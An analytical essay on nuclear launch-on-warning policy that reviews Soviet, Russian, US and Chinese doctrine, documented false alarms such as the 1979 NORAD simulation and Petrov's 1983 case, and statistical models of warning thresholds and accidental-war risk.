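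The Soviet Union built its command system around retaliating after an attack. In the second half of the 1960s, Podvig writes, a dispute between missile designers led to a high-level commission on strategy. The commission recommended this approach, and the leadership rejected launch on warning. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and without forward radars Soviet leaders would have had very little time to act on a warning. The designers also aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision.

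In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. If an alarm looked serious, the leaders could send a preliminary command, which activated the channels for transmitting an order. Since this command launched nothing, they could send it on weaker evidence than a launch would require. The General Staff's command center then waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders could order a launch only after receiving it. They could also choose not to respond, for instance if there was a single explosion that looked accidental.

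The first explosions could kill the leaders, so the preliminary command also gave a reserve command post conditional authority to launch. Its crew had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that both the leadership and the General Staff's center were gone. They could then use Perimeter, a system of command missiles that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to the silos.

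Under this arrangement, often called the "Dead Hand," someone in the chain of command would have had to judge the situation, although how much freedom the reserve crew had is unknown. People often describe the system as fully automatic, and Soviet officials did discuss an automatic mode in the 1980s, which they might have switched on in a crisis after notifying the adversary. According to Podvig, the documents show that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated that way.

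In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began shifting toward launching from under attack. It would still wait for explosions before firing, but it hardened its forces so that missiles could take off while neighboring silos were being hit. It also accepted heavy losses. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

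Some Soviet officials described a different policy at the time. Georgy Arbatov, a leading specialist on the United States, told an American official in 1969 that neither side would wait and both would empty their silos. Arbatov may have been trying to deter, and he did not run the command system. Podvig has better evidence on procedure, but much of it comes from memoirs and interviews, and he accepts that launch on warning was technically possible. He makes a strong case that a superpower could design its deterrent around waiting for confirmed explosions, but he cannot prove that frightened leaders would have kept to that design.

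### What governments say now

Russia's published doctrine now allows launch on warning. The 2020 version lists "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. In 2024 the government added another condition, reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means". The new wording covers aircraft and other weapons that may carry no nuclear warheads, which makes a warning harder to interpret.

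Podvig reads these texts as a clear sign that Russia could launch on warning data alone, but not as proof that it prefers to. The wording may be meant to make an attacker less certain. He expects the basic Soviet procedure to have survived because the reasons for it have not changed. This is reasonable for the reasons involving the radars and the mobile missiles, but less so for accuracy, since one of his reasons for the Soviet choice was the poor accuracy of American missiles in the 1970s.

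The United States does not forbid a president to launch on warning, but it plays down the need to do so. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) states that a credible response does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy, which concedes much of the critics' case about retaliation. The president directed the Pentagon to keep reducing any pressure to launch during an attack. Silo missiles stay on day-to-day alert, and a human remains "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions.

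That guidance is now under review. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators he planned no new Nuclear Posture Review, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reported. By August he was describing a "relook at the employment guidance", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026).

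According to press reports cited in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the review may put less weight on "damage limitation", the requirement to destroy or disable an enemy's nuclear forces before they can do harm. Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang argue in the association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) that this requirement encourages Russia and China to launch sooner in a crisis, before American weapons can destroy theirs. Dropping it would also remove one reason for the United States to launch quickly. But Colby and Correll said little about long-range forces in their August remarks, so the future of launch under attack remains unclear.

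China appears to be moving toward launch on warning. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) calls the capability "early warning counterstrike" and judges that China probably made progress on it in 2024. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command center in three to four minutes, about as fast as the American system in Blair's timeline. Large radars can probably confirm the alert. China has likely loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles. In December 2024, it fired several long-range missiles in quick succession, as such a counterstrike would require.

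These are American assessments, and most are qualified with "probably" or "likely". In testimony to a House subcommittee, Gebara (2026) was firmer and described a "policy shift" toward launch on warning. China's government has not confirmed such a shift. The State Council Information Office wrote in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) that China was improving its early warning and "rapid response", but the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* treats the latter phrase as falling short of confirmation. Sensors and practice launches are clearer evidence of China's capabilities than of its leaders' decisions.

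In a foreign ministry statement quoted in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), China also promises never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Launching on warning could arguably fit that promise if the warning were correct, since the other side would already have fired. If the warning were false, China would have broken its promise and started a nuclear war.

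## False alarms on record

A country that plans to launch on warning relies on someone recognizing every false alarm before the deadline for an order. People have always managed this so far. Some alarms ended almost at once. In October 1960, an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Officers soon realized the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Other alarms went much further up the chain of command.

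### Simulated attacks taken for real

On 13 January 1978, a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar station in the Soviet Far East. To show how the system worked, the unit's commander ran the station's live computer in training mode, without telling the headquarters above him. The training data showed a missile attack from China. According to Podvig, the station generated an alarm that reached every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command center canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. Podvig does not explain how its officers knew the alarm was false. In March 1979, operators used the trajectory of an American missile for calibration, and the Soviet system processed it as real. Neither alarm set off the procedure for retaliation.

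The best-known American case came on 9 November 1979. Screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command center and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and silo missiles, all showed a mass Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. Because the pattern appeared at several command posts, it didn't look like a local fault.

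NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, also attributes the false alarm to test data that entered the live computers. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

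The alarm led to a threat assessment conference and military preparations. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft. *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, a 1981 article by Sheena Phillips, adds that the crews of about 1,000 Minuteman silos went on alert.

The alarm ended because the sensors had not detected anything. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), it took six minutes to find that satellite data did not confirm the attack. A later National Security Archive posting reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD reached its conclusion in eight minutes. In Blair's timeline for a land-based attack, the alarm would have ended just before the president started to deliberate, whether the check took six minutes or eight. If the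 screens had shown only submarine missiles with a 12-minute flight, the same check would have taken at least half the flight time.

Signals fabricated by accident caused the alarms of both 1978 and 1979. The data came from simulated attacks, so they could look convincing, and in 1979 officers had to check the sensors to learn that the attack wasn't real. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test facility so that nobody would have to test software on the live system. GAO concluded that this type of alarm should not happen again. That is probably true of alarms caused by test data, but the facility could not stop false data that entered the system some other way.

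Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote secretly to President Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned by press reports that nobody had told top American leaders about it at the time. The Carter administration replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought the reply insulting, and wrote that such alerts were not rare and that officials were too complacent about them. When reporters asked the Pentagon the following year whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one and start a chain reaction, an official would not rule it out.

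### The faulty circuit of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a 46-cent circuit began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Hart and Goldwater describe what happened on 3 June. At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller sent the alert crews to their bombers to start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then SAC's display showed land-based missiles, and some time later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

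All the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Unlike the data from the November simulation, the numbers also did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack. NORAD could not see the false messages because it had no display of what its equipment was sending out.

The alarm was harder to end than to recognize as false. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggers precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

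Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning recurred. SAC crews went to their aircraft again. GAO lists this as a fifth threat assessment conference for 1979 and 1980, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, ranks it below that level. The memo is probably right, since it matches Hart and Goldwater's count of four. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter the next day that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, though engineers later concluded that the circuit was the cause.

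NORAD changed the format of its line-check messages and added a display of everything it sent out. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines' mistake. GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that the false warnings of those years had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because Hart and Goldwater were considering the risk of a nuclear launch and thought starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution. But a rival could have mistaken this for preparations to attack.

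One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at night reporting that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he got a third call, reporting that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that day's alarm began in the middle of the night and the faulty circuit would produce a number made up of only twos and zeros, like 2,200. The first figure, 250, doesn't fit this pattern, but Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story years later.

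According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, the Pentagon told William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon, and he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". This was probably the alarm of 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine missile.

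### Petrov and the alarm of September 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning center reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States, then several more. Chatham House, a London research institute, puts the total at five. The satellite was part of Oko, a system the military had accepted for service only nine months earlier. An official commission reportedly found that Oko's software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The usual explanation is that sunlight had reflected onto the infrared sensors.

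Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov led the shift at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' control center southwest of Moscow. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. Podvig writes that they also looked at the satellite's picture and that it did not confirm a launch, but Chatham House writes that bad weather prevented a visual check. Petrov reported the alarm as false, although he later said he had thought the odds that it was real were 50/50.

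He doubted the warning for several reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles and to come from more than one base. No radar had confirmed the launches. The computer had given the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him suspicious because the system was not capable of such certainty. He also knew that the satellites were new and that false alarms happened.

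In the standard account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Chatham House writes that the alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation". Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov was on duty only because a colleague was ill. He had an engineering background and had spent weeks debugging the center's main computer, so another officer might have trusted the computer more.

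Podvig thinks this account exaggerates the danger. The computers seem to have sent the first alarm automatically to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and Podvig finds no evidence that officers there were ready to believe this one or considered acting on it. He thinks they would probably have recognized it as false without Petrov. Even if the officers had believed it, the leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command, which did not itself launch missiles.

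Like Podvig, Chatham House describes the preliminary command as the next step, which Petrov's report prevented, and accepts that the Soviet Union probably planned to launch under attack and not on warning. They disagree mainly about what frightened leaders would have done next. Podvig's account of the procedure makes an immediate launch very unlikely. His claim that others would have caught the mistake is weaker, because it relies on a lack of evidence in a record he calls fragmentary. Soviet radars would have taken a long time to show that no missiles were coming, so without Petrov's report the leaders could have spent much of that time with a satellite warning and nothing to contradict it.

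### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the upper atmosphere. The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was much larger than any launched from the site before. It flew toward the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometers, within view of a Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. By all indications, the warning system generated an alarm.

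It is unclear how far up the chain of command the alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase" to talk to military leaders. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) accept that the alarm reached Yeltsin, and call the incident the only case they know of in which a false warning led an American or Russian leader to explicitly consider an immediate nuclear response.

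Podvig doubts this happened. No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the suitcases that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. Early reports were unreliable. The Interfax news agency reported that missile defenses had intercepted the rocket, although Russia had none in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later. Podvig adds that even if the leaders did hold a conference, they could at most have sent the preliminary command, and no account claims that they sent it.

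Podvig's doubts are reasonable, although the evidence for the later demonstration is a private letter from Blair. The alarm clearly reached some command center in Moscow, but there is too little evidence to conclude that Yeltsin was close to ordering a launch. The case shows that a real rocket can set off a false alarm in a calm period, even when its owners have announced the launch. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

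### The cases compared

| Alarm | What produced the signal | How far it travelled | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1978, Soviet Union | Training data on a live radar computer | General Staff | Until about 7 minutes before predicted impact | Not known; the early-warning army's command center called it off |
| November 1979, United States | Test data in live computers | Threat assessment conference; fighters and airborne command post took off | 6 to 8 minutes | Sensors had detected nothing |
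| 3 June 1980, United States | Faulty circuit that changed zeros to twos | Threat assessment conference; probably the national security adviser | Recognized within minutes, though false data kept arriving | No sensor detections, an illogical pattern and conflicting displays |
| September 1983, Soviet Union | Software that misread light, probably reflected sunlight | Probably the General Staff | Minutes; exact time unclear | Petrov's judgment and the lack of confirmation |
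| January 1995, Russia | A real research rocket | A command center in Moscow; the president's role is disputed | Unclear | Unclear |

The first three cases involved fabricated signals. In the other two, the sensors detected something real, but the system or its operators misread it. Two-sensor confirmation works well against misread sunlight but less well against false data that enter the system after the sensors, unless officers can also see the sensors' own readings.

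Officers often doubted the equipment because it had failed before. In the mid-1970s, about 30 command centers of the Soviet missile forces received an order to go on combat alert because of a technical fault. Only one obeyed, and the others recognized the order as a mistake. Podvig counts this distrust among the reasons false alarms did not become more dangerous. It is an awkward safeguard, because officers who distrust their equipment may also dismiss a genuine warning.

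### Counting the alarms

The best yearly figures are in Marsh's 1985 thesis and came from NORAD. They are counts of the conferences officers held, so one event could appear in more than one column.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
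| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Conferences on a possible threat became nearly six times as common in six years, but false alarms did not necessarily increase as much. Marsh attributes the rise in conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. Researchers who treated every such conference as a false alarm therefore overestimated how fast the danger was growing.

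The counts of zero after 1980 are also hard to interpret. Marsh writes that no false alarms had occurred since then, but she counts only those that led to a threat assessment conference. She adds that NORAD had become less likely to call a conference if the sensor site did not confirm the warning. GAO found in 1985 that "false events have not stopped". Better equipment may have reduced serious alarms, but the change in procedure would have lowered the count even without it.

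Marsh used the six threat assessment conferences to estimate how long it might take for a false alarm to cause a war. She counted them as a rate of one false alarm a year, although her table covers seven years and at least one of the six, in March 1980, involved real Soviet missiles. She calculated that if the president acted on warnings from a single kind of sensor, the expected time until an accidental war would be at least one year. This is a minimum because it assumes every alarm would last long enough to persuade a president.

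Her result is very different if two kinds of sensor must agree. Two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time she allows for launching, so the second would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the chance of that is about 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051. The expected wait for such an overlap is the inverse, about 19,467 years.

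That figure holds only if the alarms are independent. If one false alarm in 1,000 came from a fault that corrupted the data from both kinds of sensor, the wait would fall to about 1,000 years. Errors can be shared, as in November 1979, when a single mistake put the same false attack on the screens of several command posts.

### A model of war by mistake

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false warning. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. In their main route to war, a false alarm reaches a threat assessment conference, officers pass it up to the leader, and the leader orders a launch. The yearly rate of war by this route is the yearly rate of such alarms multiplied by the probability of each later step. If the rates for all the routes add up to x, the chance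 of at least one such war in t years is 1 − e^(−xt).

A second route matters only in a crisis. Officers might fail to resolve a lower-level alarm before the decision window closes, and leaders might then treat it as a sign of attack. If alarms take y minutes to resolve on average and the window is w minutes, then in the model the share still unresolved when the window closes is e^(−w/y). If the average were two minutes, for example, about 3 percent of alarms would outlast a seven-minute window and 22 percent would outlast a three-minute one.

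The alarm rates come from Marsh's table, and the model applies them to both countries. Barrett and colleagues put the annual chance of a US-Russian crisis at 0 to 6 percent, with 2 percent most likely, and assume that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. They also include the chance that one country mistakes nuclear terrorism for an attack by the other, but this adds little to the result. They ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from these ranges.

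| Assumption | Average yearly chance | Median yearly chance | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm in calm times or in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would do so only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are more informative than the averages. In the second row, the top of the range is 5,000 times the bottom. Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

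Much of this uncertainty comes from the last step, a leader's decision to launch, because it has never happened. For such events, the model starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for the number of times the event could have happened but didn't. With n such occasions, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). If the 1995 alarm is the only one that ever reached a leader, this gives a one-in-three chance that a leader would launch. If Podvig is right that it never reached Yeltsin, there are no such occasions and the estimate rises to one in two, even though the 1995 incident would then have been less dangerous. This shows how little evidence there is for the estimate.

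The model also treats Russian procedures as roughly equivalent to American ones. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching, the model overstates the Soviet share of the risk. It may fit better now that Russia's published doctrine allows launch on warning.

Comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals because an error in the alarm rates affects both sides of a comparison. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the first median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent, because leaders would have longer to resolve an alarm. If both kept their forces at lowered alert half the time, it would fall to 0.5 percent. The second result follows almost directly from an assumption that no false alarm could cause a launch while forces were at lowered alert.

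### What a record without war can show

Barrett and colleagues use a standard statistical test to calculate a rough upper limit on the risk from the number of years without an accidental war. If the risk is the same every year and n years pass without a war, the highest yearly risk consistent with the record at the 95 percent confidence level is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is about 8 percent for the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, and just under 6 percent if the period is extended to 2026.

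The record is even less useful for choosing between lower estimates. The chance of getting through 37 years without a war is 47 percent at a risk of 2 percent a year and 96 percent at 0.1 percent a year. The peaceful record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, although the higher risk is 20 times as large. The comparison may also overstate the record's value as evidence, because a large enough nuclear war could have left nobody to study it.

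Marsh's table lists 999 conferences on possible threats in seven years, none of which led to a launch. By the same test, the chance of a launch per conference is probably below 0.3 percent. But at 143 conferences a year, that limit would still allow about 0.43 launches a year. Seven years without a launch would give the same yearly limit without counting the conferences. The number of alarms caught shows that officers handle each one well, but it isn't further proof of safety, because each alarm is also a chance to fail.

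These false alarms mostly came in calm periods, when officers had good reason to think an attack unlikely. Podvig considers this expectation one of the main safeguards, because it let people like Petrov dismiss a warning. A serious crisis would weaken it. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair, who says NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about an enemy's intentions. Positive signs from any two gave high confidence that an attack was under way. If intelligence already pointed to war, a false alarm from one kind of sensor could have produced that confidence.

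False warnings occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 but stayed almost unknown for many years. According to the National Security Archive, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. He also criticizes officials for blaming a cheap chip or one person's mistake instead of the way they had designed the system. Because those alarms came in calm periods, they can neither confirm nor refute his first point. His criticism of the design is supported by NORAD's practice of testing its lines with messages in the format of a real attack warning.

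Newer counts might settle some of these questions, but Barrett and colleagues report that NORAD has not released any since the mid-1980s. They suggest this may be why they know of no later American alarms of this kind. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that the alarms stopped. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without leading to alerts.

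Even the old figures have gaps. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data from faulty computers or communications equipment, and its spokesmen estimated that this happened two or three times a year. Almost no documents describe such incidents on the Soviet side. If NORAD published new totals, they would be hard to compare with Marsh's because the sensors, the conferences and the criteria for calling them have changed. A useful release would also have to list the cause of each alarm, how far it escalated and how long officers took to resolve it.

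## The trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks

The less evidence a warning system requires before reporting an attack, the fewer real attacks it will miss and the more false alarms it will raise. The people who run the system have to choose how much evidence to require. Signal detection theory describes this choice mathematically. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, traces the theory to military work on detecting aircraft with radar. Radiologists now use it to judge how well they read scans.

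### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a computer scores sensor data by how much it looks like a missile attack. When there is no attack, most scores are low, but they vary because of sunlight, interference and faults. During an attack, they vary around a higher average. A graph of how often each score occurs in each situation would show two overlapping humps, and a score in the overlap could have come from either situation.

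The threshold is the score above which the system reports an attack. The hit rate is the share of real attacks that score above it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without an attack that score above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The closer together the humps are, the worse the trade-off. Statisticians measure the distance between them in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from its average. If both humps are bell curves of the same width and their averages are three standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them catches 93 percent of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 7 percent. Moving the threshold to catch 99 percent of attacks raises the false-alarm rate to 25 percent, while moving it the other way to cut false alarms to 1 percent reduces the share of attacks caught to 75 percent.

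Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. A better sensor has a higher curve, while changing the threshold only moves the system along its existing curve. The separation between the humps, written d′, equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) at any point on the curve, where z converts a rate into standard deviations. For a hit rate of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 25 percent, d′ is 2.33 − (−0.67), or 3.

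McClelland recommends judging a detector by this separation, not by the percentage of its reports that are correct. That percentage is almost uninformative for rare events, because a nuclear warning system that never reported an attack would have been right every day so far.

Marsh wrote that nobody can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. That is true if the evidence stays the same, but better sensors or more time can reduce both. Because of this trade-off, crews can adjust their rate of anomalous reports but never bring it to zero, as STRATCOM admitted in its 2011 instruction.

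### What an alarm means

If a sensor catches 99 percent of attacks, it does not follow that an alarm has a 99 percent chance of being real. That also depends on the false-alarm rate and on the base rate, which is how likely an attack was before the alarm. Bayes' rule combines the three:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The factor in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the alarm is when there is an attack than when there isn't.

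In an example with invented numbers, a sensor catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, so its likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. In a calm period, the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. An alarm raises the odds to about 0.0099 to 1, or a chance of about 1 percent. Counting days gives the same result, since a million such days would bring about 100 false alarms and one attack.

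Suppose that in a crisis the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 1,000. The same alarm from the same sensor then gives odds of 9.9 to 1 that the attack is real, or a chance of about 91 percent.

If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also reports an attack, the likelihood ratio applies twice. Even on the calm day, the odds of an attack rise to 98 to 1, a probability of about 99 percent. If the second sensor was in a position to detect an attack and didn't, that is evidence against one.

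| Evidence | Chance of attack, calm day | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alarms; the other could not have detected anything yet | 1% | 91% |
| One sensor alarms; the other could have detected an attack but did not | 0.01% | 9% |
| Both sensors alarm | 99% | over 99.99% |

The first two rows differ only in whether the second sensor has had time to detect an attack. With these numbers, a satellite alarm in a crisis would mean a 91 percent chance of attack if a president started deliberating before the radars could detect anything, as in Blair's timeline. If the radars had still detected nothing a few minutes later, the chance would fall to 9 percent.

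Requiring two sensors to confirm an attack also means missing more attacks. If each sensor misses 1 percent of attacks, a rule that requires both to report will miss about 2 percent. A rule that accepts either sensor would miss only one attack in 10,000, but it would produce twice as many false alarms as a single sensor, and an alarm on a calm day would then have a 0.5 percent chance of being a real attack.

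### When the odds would justify a launch

Even a 91 percent chance of attack does not settle whether to launch, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the chance that the attack is real and M the cost of launching at a country that has not attacked. Let W be the extra cost of waiting if the attack is real. Launching has the lower expected cost only if p × W is greater than (1 − p) × M, or:

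p ÷ (1 − p) > M ÷ W

A leader should launch only if the odds of attack exceed the harm from a mistaken launch divided by the harm from waiting when the attack is real. The harm from waiting includes only the losses that an early launch would prevent. It leaves out most of the deaths from the attack itself, because launching does not stop warheads already in flight. If enough forces can survive to retaliate, waiting does little harm, and the odds needed to justify a launch become very high.

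If a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as waiting through a real attack, the odds that the attack is real must exceed 10 to 1 to justify launching. The single alarm in the crisis gives odds of 9.9 to 1, which is just short. If a mistaken launch is 100 times as bad, even two sensors agreeing on a calm day are not quite enough.

*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, by Standley, Nuño and Sharpe of the US National Defense University, rearranges the rule into a test of the evidence. It calculates a critical likelihood ratio from the base rate and the costs, and a leader acts only if the warning's likelihood ratio exceeds it. With a cost ratio of ten, the critical ratio is about ten million on the invented calm day and about 10,000 in the crisis. A leader can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence in a crisis, provided an attack really has become more likely.

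### What another minute buys

More time makes a warning more reliable because crews can look at the data again. Suppose they get one independent look each minute, and the distributions of scores with and without an attack are three standard deviations apart for a single look. Averaging the scores partly cancels random errors, so after n looks the distributions are 3√n standard deviations apart.

| Looks (one a minute) | False-alarm rate if the threshold catches 99% of attacks | Attacks caught if the false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of attack after an alarm in the crisis, with the 99% threshold |
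|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 70% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.21% | 93% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.012% | 99% | 89% |

Four looks make this weak sensor almost as good as the one in the earlier example. Losing the fourth minute, and with it the fourth look, would reduce the chance that a crisis alarm is real from 89 to 33 percent. On the calm day, an alarm would be more likely to be real than false only after six looks. Blair allows three minutes for the first assessment of satellite data, so one minute more or less could matter a great deal if real looks were similar to these.

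The crews must combine the looks for this to work. If they reported an attack as soon as any single look crossed the one-look threshold, the chance of a false alarm would rise with every look, from 25 percent after one to 68 percent after four. For the same reason, a false-alarm rate means little without a unit of time. A system that tested its data every minute, with a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm on each test, would raise a false alarm about once a week.

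Crews also don't have to fix the number of looks in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the general theory, called sequential testing, during the Second World War. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios from each look and compares the running product with two limits. The tester accepts the signal as real if the product passes the upper limit and dismisses it if the product falls below the lower one. Otherwise, the tester looks again. For given error rates and independent looks of the same quality, no other test needs fewer looks on average.

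The test would match the error rates in the last row of the table with an upper limit of about 8,250 and a lower limit of about 0.01. It would take an average of about 1.7 looks when there was no attack and 2.7 when there was, instead of four every time. It would dismiss nearly half of the harmless signals after a single look.

The weakness of sequential testing in nuclear warning is that the decision window may close before the evidence reaches either limit. In this example, about 6 percent of real attacks and about 1 percent of harmless signals would still be between the limits after the fourth look. If the window closed then, these cases would need a default rule. Marsh cites a definition of launch on warning, used by the modelers Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, under which any signal that officers cannot call a non-threat counts as a threat and leads to a launch. Under the opposite default,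 an undecided signal would not lead to a launch. A shorter window leaves more cases to the default, so the choice of default can matter more than either limit.

Waiting for a second kind of sensor also uses up decision time. In the supplement to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), the most likely decision time for a US president facing land-based missiles is about 20 minutes with one kind of sensor and 15 with two. Those five minutes give the president much more certainty. For submarine missiles, the second sensor cuts the time from about three minutes to practically none, so a leader facing a close launch can't have both the second sensor and time to think. Both sets of estimates are longer than Blair's.

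### Thresholds in practice

American warning crews already use different thresholds for different users. Short-range missiles reach troops abroad within minutes, so commanders there have adopted a policy called "assured" warning. The 2011 instruction, as Hayes quotes it, prioritizes the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". Warning of a strategic attack, however, has to be both timely and unambiguous.

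Under the decision rule, it makes sense to warn troops even if an attack is unlikely, because sending them into shelters for no reason does far less harm than missing a missile that could kill them. A crew can also cancel a false report, which is not possible with a missile launch. The first crew to detect a missile reports it by voice at once, then the Missile Warning Center asks the other crews what they have and issues a corrected summary. If there was no missile, the crew sends a cancellation.

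The danger is that a report made to the looser standard could influence people who need the stricter one, because the same satellites and control station serve both purposes. STRATCOM requires crews to label each missile's type correctly because the label prompts action at higher levels, and it lists mislabeling among the reporting errors it expects. Hayes worries that a regional event could escalate within minutes through a warning system that is now more centralized. He gives no example, but the shared equipment makes the concern reasonable.

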